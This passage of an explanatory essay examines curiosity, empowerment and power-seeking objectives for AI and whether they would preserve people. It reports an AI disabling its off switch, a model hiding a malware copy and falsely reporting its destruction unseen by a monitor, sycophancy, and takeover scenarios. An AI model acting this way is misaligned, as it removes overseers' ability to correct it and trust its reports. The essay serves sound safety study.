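In a small world where events never repeat, a program can compute all this by starting from the end states and working backwards. For larger worlds, the 2025 paper describes learning in two phases. The robot first learns how a person would behave for each possible goal, assuming the person expects the worst action the robot hasn't promised to avoid. It then keeps this model fixed and learns its own policy, with human power as its reward. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle down reliably. They are less sure of the second, in which the robot's behaviour and its estimate of human power keep changing each other.

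A test of the method used a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of the way.

This shows that the objective can produce several steps of useful help without anyone specifying the task. It doesn't show that the new measure is better than the old one, because opening the door would also have raised the person's empowerment. The test included only one person, so it couldn't involve fairness, the feature that most distinguishes the proposal. The paper describes a version with neural networks but gives no results for it.

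The November 2026 follow-up compares the measures more directly, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and no traps such as the useless toggle board. Even so, empowerment and individual power ranked the states only moderately alike. For about four in five pairs of states from the same environment, both measures ranked the same state higher.

The follow-up also examines a possible substitute for individual power, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a machine gives a person whichever of two things they want 90% of the time and otherwise gives them nothing. If its outputs are swapped, so that asking for one thing brings the other, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about what the person wanted (0.9 bits in both cases). But the person never gets it, so their individual power collapses.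 High individual power guarantees at least a certain amount of goal revelation, whereas neither high revelation nor high empowerment guarantees that people can reach any goal at all.

The follow-up doesn't claim that any of the three quantities would be a safe objective on its own. Its main warning about individual power is that a robot with any influence over the list of goals could raise its score by changing the list. Even an accurate list can distort the result, because the formula gives every goal the same weight. Suppose the list contains one goal of finding work and a thousand goals of having a particular wallpaper, all within reach. Losing any chance of work would then lower the person's power by about 0.0014 bits, while adding another thousand reachable wallpaper goals would raise it by about one bit.

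Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that no separate list is needed. The weights would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides up the world. A model that distinguished a thousand wallpapers but only two kinds of working life would reintroduce the same distortion.

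## Would interest in humans last, and would it need living people?

A curious AI would keep humanity only if living people could still teach it something it couldn't learn without them. How long they could do so depends partly on which curiosity reward the AI has. Some of these rewards fall to zero after long study, while others continue even when nothing is left to learn.

Nobody can calculate these rewards for a human population. A coin is simple enough to calculate exactly, and it already separates the formulas.

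### What a coin can teach

Suppose an AI finds a bent coin and has no idea how often it lands heads, so that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior). Before the first toss, the AI's uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Somebody who knew the coin's exact bias would still be unsure of the result, but less so. Averaged over all possible biases, their uncertainty is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits. The difference is what the AI should expect the first toss to reveal about the bias:

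1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

The second toss should reveal 0.20 bits and the tenth 0.06. After many tosses, the range of biases that still look plausible narrows in proportion to 1/√n. The AI's knowledge of the bias therefore grows as ½ ln n, and the nth toss adds about

1/(2n) nats

where a nat is a larger unit of information, equal to 1.44 bits. The hundredth toss is worth about 0.007 bits. The gains never stop completely, but the first thousand tosses reveal about 4.4 bits between them, and the next 999,000 only about 5 more.

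The AI learns nothing from flipping a coin it already knows to be fair. The table measures prediction error as surprise, in bits. An outcome with a probability of ½ has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of ¼ has 2 bits.

| Reward | Bent coin, after long study | Coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | About 0.72 bits a toss, on average | 1 bit a toss |
| Learning progress | Falls towards 0 | 0 |
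| Information gain | Falls towards 0 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus for each side | Falls towards 0, but slowly | Falls towards 0, but slowly |

Only the reward for prediction error lasts, and it ends up favouring the fair coin. The novelty bonus for the coin falls because there are only two sides to count. But a screen of a hundred dots, each black or white at random, can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so an AI that counted pictures would find nearly every one new.

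People would keep surprising an AI rewarded in either of these ways, but so would a screen of random noise, which the AI could make as large as it liked. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that humans may be more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than humans. An AI whose curiosity meant seeking complexity might behave well in training and later replace people with noise.

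Learning progress and information gain avoid this problem, but an AI with either objective can lose interest in people. If people taught it a steady amount u each year, their lessons would be worth 100u in total at a discount factor of 0.99. If their lessons shrank like the coin's, to u/2 in the second year and u/n in the nth, the total would be about 4.7u. After a century of study, the lessons still to come would be worth only about 0.6u.

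Humanity is a richer subject than a coin, but how much this helps depends on the kind of richness. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, study how much a sequence's past reveals about its future. If a model with a finite number of unknown quantities describes the source, this amount grows logarithmically, as with the coin, and in proportion to the number of unknowns. There is far more to learn from a source with a billion unknowns, but the amount each new observation adds still shrinks as 1/n. If no finite number is enough, the total can grow as a power law instead. If it grows as √n, for example, the millionth observation adds 1/2,000 of a unit, compared with 1/2,000,000 if the total grows as ½ ln n.

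Unlike people, the coin also never changes. Suppose somebody re-bends it after every hundred tosses, and the AI knows when this happens but not what the new bias is. The AI can then learn about 2.7 bits about each new bias, and the supply never ends. A civilisation that keeps changing its habits, with new languages, technologies and kinds of government, might be like this. Nobody has measured whether human history is closer to the re-bent coin or the ordinary one, and an AI far more intelligent than people might find patterns in the changes.

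### The noisy television

Researchers have known about the attraction of noise for decades. The best-known demonstration is part of *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), in which Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. The reward was the agent's error in predicting a summary of the next screen. The agents received no signal that a game had ended, so dying was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

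They often played well anyway. In about three quarters of the Atari games, agents using one kind of summary scored more points than an agent that pressed buttons at random. In a larger run on Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times and could predict.

This gives Musk some support, because curious agents kept a complicated situation going when the alternative was a familiar one. In the game Breakout, though, the complicated situation is a half-demolished wall. The player hits a ball at rows of bricks, which disappear when struck, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict. The agent avoided losing its last life because the game would then restore the original, orderly wall. Burda and colleagues add that designers make games that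 reward exploration, which may explain why curiosity earned so many points. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

Two-player Pong bears more directly on how a curious agent treats another agent. Burda and colleagues gave both paddles to curious players. Over training, the rallies grew until they exceeded what the game's emulator could handle, and neither player learned to defeat the other. But the two players were in effect one agent, since they shared part of a neural network and a single policy chose both moves. Also, a long rally keeps observations interesting by keeping the ball moving, whereas an AI that wants to learn about people may have many other ways to keep its observations interesting.

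Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the goal, and rewarded it only for reaching the goal. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically. Pathak and colleagues had proposed using a summary that keeps only what the agent can affect, but this did not prevent the slowdown, presumably because the agent's own action changed the picture.

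With enough training, some of the agents learned to reach the goal consistently, though people often retell the experiment as a story about an agent that watches television forever. But these agents were rewarded for reaching the goal, and an AI motivated only by curiosity would have no such reward to draw it away.

### What has changed since 2018

Later work has made good progress against noise, and one experiment included something like people. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) put a robot in the middle of a simulated room, where it could only turn to look at one corner at a time. Each corner contained spheres. Some stayed still, some moved back and forth, and some wandered at random. Others behaved more like animals or people, chasing another sphere, copying its movements, or playing peekaboo by hiding when the robot stared at them.

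The robot's reward was a form of learning progress, the gap in error between its current model and a slowly updated average of its older models. Kim and colleagues compared it with other rewards in a room with three random wanderers and one lifelike behaviour, and they tested eight versions of that behaviour. In all eight, agents rewarded for prediction error looked at the lifelike spheres much less than an agent turning at random did. Agents given a novelty reward, based on a network's error in copying another network's output, did so in four versions, and agents rewarded for learning progress did so in none. The learning-progress agents' final models of the lifelike behaviour scored on average nearly 14 times as well as those of agents that turned at random.

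These agents soon concentrated on the lifelike spheres, though nobody had told them that lifelike things mattered. This is the most direct evidence that a well-chosen curiosity reward can favour living things over noise. But the preference was brief, and the agents "lost interest" as their predictions became accurate. The spheres followed fixed programs, which limited how much the agents could learn about them, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a subject that kept inventing new behaviour.

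*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes the noisy television as an open problem. The reward it proposes is also a form of learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the first network's error after the update. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

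In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, one image was always followed by itself and another by a random digit. The reward for both fell to about zero after some 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took around 400 steps, and until then it gave more reward for the random digits. A method based on how different each image was from earlier ones gave more reward for the random digits throughout.

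The same reward did well in harder tests. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, its agents reached more places than any rival in both noisy versions. One version had a wall of static, and the other showed a random photograph when the agent stood still. In another task, with a car on a hill, noise reduced the share of situations that its agents explored from 76.5% to 67%. With the older summary of what the agent can affect, noise cut that share from 91% to 13%. Without noise, however, several older rewards led agents to explore more of the hill than this one did.

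This resistance to noise comes from rewarding only improvement, which also makes the reward disappear once the agent has learned what it can. In one run on Montezuma's Revenge, the reward shrank as the agent exhausted the area it knew, then jumped when it reached a new region after about 20 million steps. A human population could similarly hold an AI's interest for a long time if it kept giving the AI new things to learn, at a rate that seemed fast to the AI.

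### Agents that want only knowledge

A more theoretical line of work studies what an ideal curious agent would do. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then updates these weights as evidence comes in.

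AIXI needs somebody to supply its reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proposed an agent that doesn't, a *knowledge-seeking agent* whose only goal is to learn about its world. Early versions sought observations they had given a low probability. This works in a world without chance, where a surprising observation always rules out some hypothesis. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in a world with chance, such an agent gets distracted by the noise, just as it would by the fair coin.

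Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore used information gain as the reward. They prove that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape. They also prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

The result about traps concerns traps for the agent, so it doesn't necessarily give a knowledge-seeking AI a reason to avoid killing everyone. Human extinction is irreversible, but it needn't trap such an AI, which would still have the rest of the universe to study. The result about learning the true environment is even less encouraging for anyone relying on curiosity to preserve humans. An AI that could predict what people would do in every situation, including situations it never created, would have nothing left to learn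 from them, though a real AI might never come close to this ideal.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested scaled-down versions of these agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The maze contained a dispenser that gave a reward at random, with a probability of three in four. In one set of runs, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once the surprise-seeking agents found it, they stayed beside it, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. Once the information-seeking agent found it, it had nothing more to learn, so every action was equally good to it and it wandered at random.

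In another set of runs, the agents also had to learn the layout of the walls and how often any dispenser gave a reward. This time the information-seeking agent ignored the dispensers' rewards and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze and was still learning from places it had already visited. The agent's own reward formula was the same in both sets of runs, but how long it stayed interested depended on how many possibilities it started with. An AI with a crude model of people could therefore lose interest in them quickly.

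If an agent ran out of things to learn, its goal would give it no preference between leaving people alone and doing anything else. It wouldn't necessarily turn against them. This indifference matters little when the agent is in a maze, but it would matter a great deal if the agent controlled the world's power stations.

### Why a knowledge-seeker might not deceive itself

An AI that seeks interesting observations might produce them by tampering with its own cameras. Ring and Orseau examine this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to change the observations that reach it.

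They argue that three kinds of agent would use the box. An agent that wants a reward signal would set the signal to its maximum. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would show itself the goal already achieved. An agent that wants to predict correctly would feed itself something easy to predict and go blind to everything else. (Alexander imagines a similar failure without a box, in which an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system empties the solar system, so that nothing is left to know.)

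The knowledge-seeking agent has less to gain from a delusion box. Suppose that worlds containing a box make up 1/8 of its starting weight, while its own actual world has a weight of 1/2⁵⁰. The agent can gain at most 3 bits by using the box, by learning that its world contains one. Everything else it sees through the box follows from its own instructions and rules nothing out. It could gain up to 50 bits by observing the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent won't consistently use the box, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for a general AI.

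They argue this, but don't prove it as a theorem, for an agent that already knows which world it is in and has unlimited computing power. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly. With unlimited computing power, an agent can't be surprised by the output of its own program, but a real AI could be. Yudkowsky's encryption device exploits this weakness when the reward is progress in compression.

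Even if the argument is right, it gives a knowledge-seeking AI a reason to observe the real world instead of a false picture of it. That supports only part of Musk's case, because the real world would still contain plenty to observe without people.

### Scans, simulations and small samples

An AI that still had much to learn about humans might not need eight billion of them living freely. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and then simulate humans in any situation. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, it could use crude ones, like the citizens of the city-building game SimCity, who have few traits beyond preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and study the copies until it lost interest in them too.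 He compares this with scientists who built colonies of very happy rats, observed the results, and went back to less pleasant experiments.

No calculation supports this prediction, but the coin example suggests why a sample might appeal to an AI. Suppose the AI wants to know what share of humanity would keep a lost wallet, and treats each person as one toss. Observing all eight billion people would give it about 15.8 bits of information about that share. Observing a thousand, or about one person in eight million, would give it 4.4 bits, over a quarter of the total.

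A sample is much less useful for other questions. If the AI wants to know about each person, studying a thousand people tells it little about the rest. It also couldn't learn from a thousand people how a city of ten million gets its food, or how a rumour spreads across a continent. The number of people it needs depends on its questions, and the usual curiosity formulas don't favour questions that require many people.

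An AI interested in people might simulate them instead of studying living ones. An ideal learner would learn nothing about real people this way, because the output follows from the scans and rules that went in, and it would already have drawn every conclusion from those. Adding random numbers would only add noise. But a real AI has limited computing power, so it could learn from running a simulation, just as a chess player who knows all the rules can learn from working out a position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure such a learner can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to it. A simulated society could score highly on this measure. The measure ignores whether the structure is relevant to any particular purpose, so data from real people would not score higher just because the people are real.

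In either case, the AI needs living people only for facts it can't work out from its records, most obviously facts about the future. Suppose a simulated person makes the same choice as the original 99% of the time. The chance that they match on a hundred choices in a row is 37%, and on a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000. People also affect one another, so each difference causes more. A simulation might show what a society like ours could do, but it would soon stop matching what ours would have done, and nobody could rerun history to find out.

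This is probably the best reason to think that a curious AI would need living people. However, it requires future human history to be informative as well as unrepeatable. Each toss of a fair coin is a unique event, but it provides no information gain. Similarly, if the weather in one town decides a close election, the AI may learn almost nothing from the result about how people vote.

Studying living people could expose mistakes in the AI's model of them. A simulation built on a false theory of human behaviour would keep producing results that fit the theory, and only evidence from real people could show that it was wrong. For many purposes, however, a small reserve population would be enough for such checks. To test a theory about how whole societies develop, the AI would need large societies and would have to leave them mostly alone. This is the only argument here that leads from curiosity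 to something like a free humanity. The AI would have to care about large-scale history in particular, and learn more from ours than from simulated civilisations, which could also keep changing and might run thousands of times faster. Even then, it would choose any other use of Earth that taught it more.

The substitutes would preserve only the people in the sample in the ordinary sense. If a simulation were detailed enough for its inhabitants to be conscious, some people might count them as human survivors. Alexander doesn't know whether they would be conscious, and he expects the AI wouldn't care.

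### Learning from people what is interesting

All of these rewards define interest without mentioning people. Another approach, from research on *open-endedness*, is to let human judgement define it. This research aims to build systems that keep inventing and learning new tasks indefinitely. Such a system can get stuck generating tasks that are learnable but pointless, like a hundred slight variations on stacking the same blocks. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using foundation models, large AI models trained on huge amounts of human writing and other data, to pick out the tasks that people would find interesting. The reasoning is that these models have learned what people consider novel or worthwhile, which nobody has managed to write down as a formula.

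A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has a model generate the tasks and write the code for the environments in which an agent attempts them. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. The method was inspired by scientific publishing, in which researchers build on a few earlier results and then check the literature to see whether their idea is new.

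These systems are designed to produce capable agents, not to protect anyone, but the same method would answer several objections to a curious AI. People find static dull, so a model of human taste should give a noisy television a low score, and Yudkowsky's encryption device should soon score no higher. People are also fascinated by other people, so an AI that shared their taste would be more likely to care about friendships, cities and music than about how fingerprints form.

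It would do so because human preferences had become part of its goal in another way. Looks's proposal to weight compression progress by subject matter added those preferences openly, whereas a learned model picks them up from its training data. Musk wanted curiosity partly to avoid deciding whose morality to build into an AI, but learned interestingness requires a similar decision about whose interests the model should learn.

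Human interest is also a poor guide to human welfare. People read avidly about murders and wars but seldom about peaceful villages. An AI with a perfect model of what people find interesting might prefer a world full of disasters to a contented one. Since *OMNI-EPIC* judges each task against an archive of earlier ones, the AI could also come to rate ordinary life as uninteresting once it was no longer new, as readers do. With an imperfect model, a very capable AI might also find tasks that the model rated highly by mistake, much as Yudkowsky's device exploits Schmidhuber's formula.

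Once trained, a model of human taste doesn't need living humans, because it would rate tasks the same way if everyone whose writing had shaped it were dead. Designers could instead have the AI ask living people what interests them. That would give it a reason to keep people alive as judges, though a few hundred might be enough.

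## Would seeking knowledge or control put people in danger?

An AI could be curious about people and still kill them by accident. An agent sometimes has to try an action to learn its effects, and some effects are irreversible. An AI that seeks control for itself is also dangerous because people can get in its way.

### Exploring where some mistakes are permanent

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, called *ergodic*, the agent can recover from every mistake, so it can safely try everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They ask what happens to an agent in a dangerous world if it explores enough to be sure of finding the best way to behave.

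The guarantee they study is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent has it if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its prospects get ever closer to the best that anyone could have from the same position:

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V(h) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from then on, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Because both values are measured from h onward, the guarantee doesn't count the losses from past mistakes. For example, an agent that has fallen down a mine shaft counts as optimal if it does as well as any policy could from the bottom of the shaft.

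Cohen and colleagues make one assumption about the real environment, that nothing the agent can do leads to near-perfect rewards forever. They call this assumption "No Heaven".

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button a thousand times and nothing good has happened. The button may be useless, but an environment in which the next press brings perfect rewards forever would have looked exactly the same so far. If the agent never presses the button again, it will fall short forever in that environment, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to press again at some point, and the same argument then applies to the next press. Cohen and colleagues prove from this that the agent must "try everything". In any recognisable situation that keeps coming up, it will carry out every plan that a computer could specify, of any length, infinitely many times.

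This ends badly if one of those plans has some probability ε of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 2%, the agent's chance of survival is 13% after 100 attempts and under 2% after 200, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape only if the opportunity disappears, so with probability 1 it either destroys itself or ends up with no recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can find no way to destroy itself has lost a great deal of its ability to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

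As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

Their proof works for any event that would show up in the agent's observations, not only the agent's destruction. The event could be the death of everybody on Earth. Eventually, either everybody would be dead or the agent would have no recognisable opportunity left to bring that about. The agent wouldn't need to have anything against people, because it can't rule out an environment in which killing everybody brings perfect rewards forever.

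### Agents that give up

The theorem sets no time limit, so "sooner or later" could mean many billions of years. It also applies only to agents with the guarantee, and an agent can be extremely capable without it. For example, AIXI, Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent agent, lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring altogether.

Cohen and colleagues show why with a simplified agent with two options. The safe one always pays half a point. The risky one pays nothing until some unknown moment, which may never come, and a full point every time after that. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the risky option already pays and a 50% chance that it never will. On a scale where a full point at every step is worth 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky option once is worth 0.5875. Ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent tries it.

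If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it will put the chance that the option never gives a reward at 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than the safe option, so the agent gives up for good. It might be wrong, but it has weighed the chance of a discovery against the reward it would lose by trying. An agent like this could decide that an experiment on all of humanity was too risky, although the risk it weighed would be to its own reward.

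An AI with curiosity as its only goal has less reason to stop experimenting, because it has no other reward to lose. It closely resembles the agent in the theorem, although that agent explores to make sure it isn't missing a better reward. Cohen and colleagues review three agents that have the guarantee. Two of them explore when they expect to gain enough information, and while exploring they behave like the knowledge-seeking agents of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter.

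### Mentors, caution and evidence

Cohen and colleagues propose having a mentor, who could be a human, explore on the agent's behalf. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes whatever action it expects to bring the most reward, but the more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They also prove that the chance of it handing over control falls to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn.

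Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on, while a reward dispenser gave 1 point three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor or the three agents with the stronger guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

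A mentor can be useful without recognising every danger. People avoid many complicated and deadly courses of action because these never occur to them, and an agent that explores only as people do will avoid them too. An overseer who vetoes dangerous plans, by contrast, has to spot the danger in each one. But Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it pursues reward, it can still misjudge which actions will bring a high one, with disastrous results. It also needs the mentor less and less, so this need doesn't give it a lasting reason to preserve people.

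Other designs add caution by having the agent plan for the worst outcome it considers plausible, or practise in a simulator first. Some allow only actions that the agent could probably reverse. That rule would forbid causing human extinction, provided that the agent's picture of the world includes people. An agent that tracks only its own position could open a valve that fills a building with gas, return to where it started and count the whole trip as reversed.

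Designers have to add all these safeguards, but a purely curious AI could also have its own reason to be careful. If it killed everyone, it could study humans only through their records.

How long this would protect people depends on how quickly the AI's learning from them slows. Suppose an AI would learn 50 bits from an experiment fatal to a population, whenever it ran the experiment. It learns 10 bits from ordinary observation in the first year, 5 in the second and 10/n in the nth. If the AI discounts later learning by 1% a year, delaying the experiment by a year reduces the experiment's value by 1% of 50 bits, or 0.5 bits. The AI therefore keeps observing until it would learn less than 0.5 bits in a year, which happens after 20 years, and then it runs the experiment. If it kept learning more than 0.5 bits from people every year, it would never run the experiment.

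### How curious are current language models?

Designers don't usually give language models a curiosity reward, but a model can still explore more than its task requires. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The framework is meant to predict which systems might escape human control. It includes curiosity, defined as exploring beyond the assigned task or the authorised limits, as one of five "misaligned motives". The others are self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy.

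The curiosity score is the average of two rates. The first is how often each model asked for clarification when given 200 ambiguous requests. The second is how often it chose to explore in 150 multiple-choice questions where exploring something unknown would reduce safety.

The questions about accepting reduced safety come closest to the danger in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The requests for clarification seem to measure something else, since an assistant that asks what an ambiguous request means is usually being careful, yet it scores as riskier than one that guesses. A model that always asked for clarification and never accepted reduced safety would score 0.5, the same as one that did the opposite.

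Models generally scored lower for curiosity than for the other motives. Many scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and for favouring AI, while scores for self-preservation and power-seeking fell in between and varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored no higher than 0.3 for curiosity. For three Qwen models, Huang and colleagues compared versions that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. Reasoning raised the average of the five motives in all three, for example from 0.29 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. How much curiosity rose can't be determined from that average, and reasoning had the largest effect on favouring AI.

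Curiosity also seems to have contributed little to Qwen3.5-27B's failures. In 32% of 400 simulated cases, the model completed a harmful task without the monitor noticing. Training against the three motives on which it scored above 0.3 reduced this rate to 25%. Training against all five, including curiosity, also reduced it to 25% but did more damage to the model's general abilities. The comparison is imperfect because the broader training made fewer passes through its examples.

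Curiosity is the stated motive in five of the 20 scenarios behind those cases. In one of them, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B played a security analyst with orders to study a piece of malicious software and then destroy it. However, the model's instructions had told it to keep a hidden copy. It hid a copy and reported that it had destroyed the sample. Its behaviour is better evidence of obedience to a bad instruction than of curiosity.

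We therefore can't conclude from these results what an AI whose lasting goal is learning would do. But they are some evidence that the models Huang and colleagues tested seldom explore recklessly by default, at least compared with how often they flatter users.

### When another person adds to an agent's control

An AI that maximises its own empowerment can have a use for people, but only in so far as they increase what its actions can bring about. Suppose an AI can move a crate to any of four places, and each choice always works. It has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment. The effect of adding a person depends on what the person does:

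| What the person does | The AI's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or nobody is there | 2 bits |
| Opens or closes a door whenever the AI asks | 3 bits |
| Half the time, moves the crate to one of the four places at random | 0.45 bits |
| Has a 1% chance at each step of switching the AI off before it acts | 1.98 bits |

The obedient person doubles the number of outcomes from four to eight, because the AI now controls the door as well as the crate. With the erratic person, the crate ends up where the AI put it five times in eight and in each of the other places one time in eight. The AI can no longer be sure of the result of its choice, and the formula subtracts that uncertainty. If the erratic person announced beforehand whether they would interfere, the AI would have 2 bits half the time and 0 bits the rest, or 1 bit on average. The AI would therefore benefit from predicting the person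 even if it couldn't influence them.

Compared with leaving the erratic person alone, the AI gains about half a bit by learning to predict them, 1.55 bits by getting rid of them and 2.55 bits by making them obey. It would therefore prefer an obedient person to a dead one. But a motor on the door would give it exactly the same gain as the person's obedience, and the formula includes no penalty for harming the person. At best, self-empowerment gives the AI a reason to keep people alive if they do what it wants, which is close to the opposite of letting them keep control of their lives.

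In the table, the person with the off switch reduces the AI's empowerment by only 0.02 bits per step. But if switching the AI off is permanent, the loss over time is much larger. At a discount factor of 0.99, the AI's total empowerment is 200 bits without the switch and about 100 bits with it. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham's robot also disabled its destroy button, but unlike that robot, this AI would attach no value to the human choice it was removing.

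At first, an AI might depend on people to run power stations and repair its computers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think that people and a self-preserving AI might then make a deal that benefited both, but that it would probably last only until the AI could take over. They think the AI would be more like an invasive species than a predator, because companies design AI to do the work people do now. A predator endangers itself if it hunts its prey to extinction, but an invader that occupies the same niche as the natives doesn't need them.

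### Does almost any goal lead to power-seeking?

An AI might seek control even if nobody made empowerment its goal. The best-known theorem about this, by Turner and colleagues, underlies the example of eleven places to settle, one of which is shutdown. Their proof reorders the rewards. Of all the ways to assign eleven different rewards to the places, only one in eleven gives shutdown the highest reward.

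More generally, suppose that one action leaves an agent with a certain set of options. Another action leaves it with a copy of that set, meaning different states with the same structure, and some further options as well. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many reorderings of any set of rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. The theorem needs several conditions:

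- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can tell which one it is in.
- The agent's goal is to maximise a discounted sum of rewards that depend on those states.
- The agent acts optimally.
- The environment contains the copy that the comparison needs.

For results about where an agent finally settles, it must also care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

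The word "most" in such results refers to a count of possible goals. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that a trained AI will avoid it. Avoiding shutdown would involve harming people only if they were blocking the AI's options.

Curiosity fits the conditions poorly because its reward depends on what the agent already knows as well as where it is. An agent may learn a lot on its first visit to a room and nothing on its second. A mathematician could include the agent's knowledge in the state, but reordering the rewards would then assign high values to arbitrary states of knowledge, including ignorance, and most of the resulting goals would have nothing to do with curiosity. A simpler and better argument is that a curious AI could learn more with more telescopes and computers, and by staying switched on.

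Philosophers have disputed the general claim that power is useful for most goals. Gallow (2024) accepts that some things are useful for most goals, but denies that seeking power is among them. Thorstad (2024) argues that existing theorems about power-seeking give little support to fears of catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that the theorems assume too much about agents' goals and situations to establish anything very general, but thinks the idea behind them is partly right.

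Tarsney replaces the repeated rewards with a decision tree, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected value. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, he gives it random goals, with every outcome equally likely to be its favourite and every ranking of outcomes possible.

He finds that power is useful for most goals in this setting, but this may not predict much, because options often can't be ranked by power. Suppose one plan would let an AI map either the oceans or the Moon, and another would let it map either the Moon or Mars. Neither plan gives it more power in general, so which one it prefers depends on what it wants to map.

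The prediction is stronger for an AI with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power than for one choosing between two research projects. An AI that could bring about any outcome could choose the one it liked best, so it would have a reason to want such power under almost any goal. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, partly because nobody yet knows how hard it will be to train such tendencies away.

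### A closer link between learning and control

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an ideal learner seeks control directly, and not only as a means to something else. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It keeps a running estimate, ζ, of how it is going to behave, and as it learns, ζ approaches the optimal policy π*. They then write an approximate form of empowerment as

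ℰ = I − D(π* ‖ ζ)

where I is the agent's empowerment and D, summed over the coming steps, measures how far ζ still is from π*. Learning reduces D to zero, which makes ℰ larger. They conclude that an ideal reinforcement learner maximises empowerment, and that power-seeking can come straight from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open.

The formula doesn't seem to support that much. As D shrinks, ℰ rises to I, but nothing here makes I larger. In the hallway with ten rooms behind one-way doors, an agent whose reward is in the seventh room learns to go there. Its estimate of its own behaviour becomes exact and D falls to zero, but the agent has shut itself in a room where its empowerment is 0 bits. In this example, ℰ has become a better estimate of the agent's control, while that control hasn't increased.

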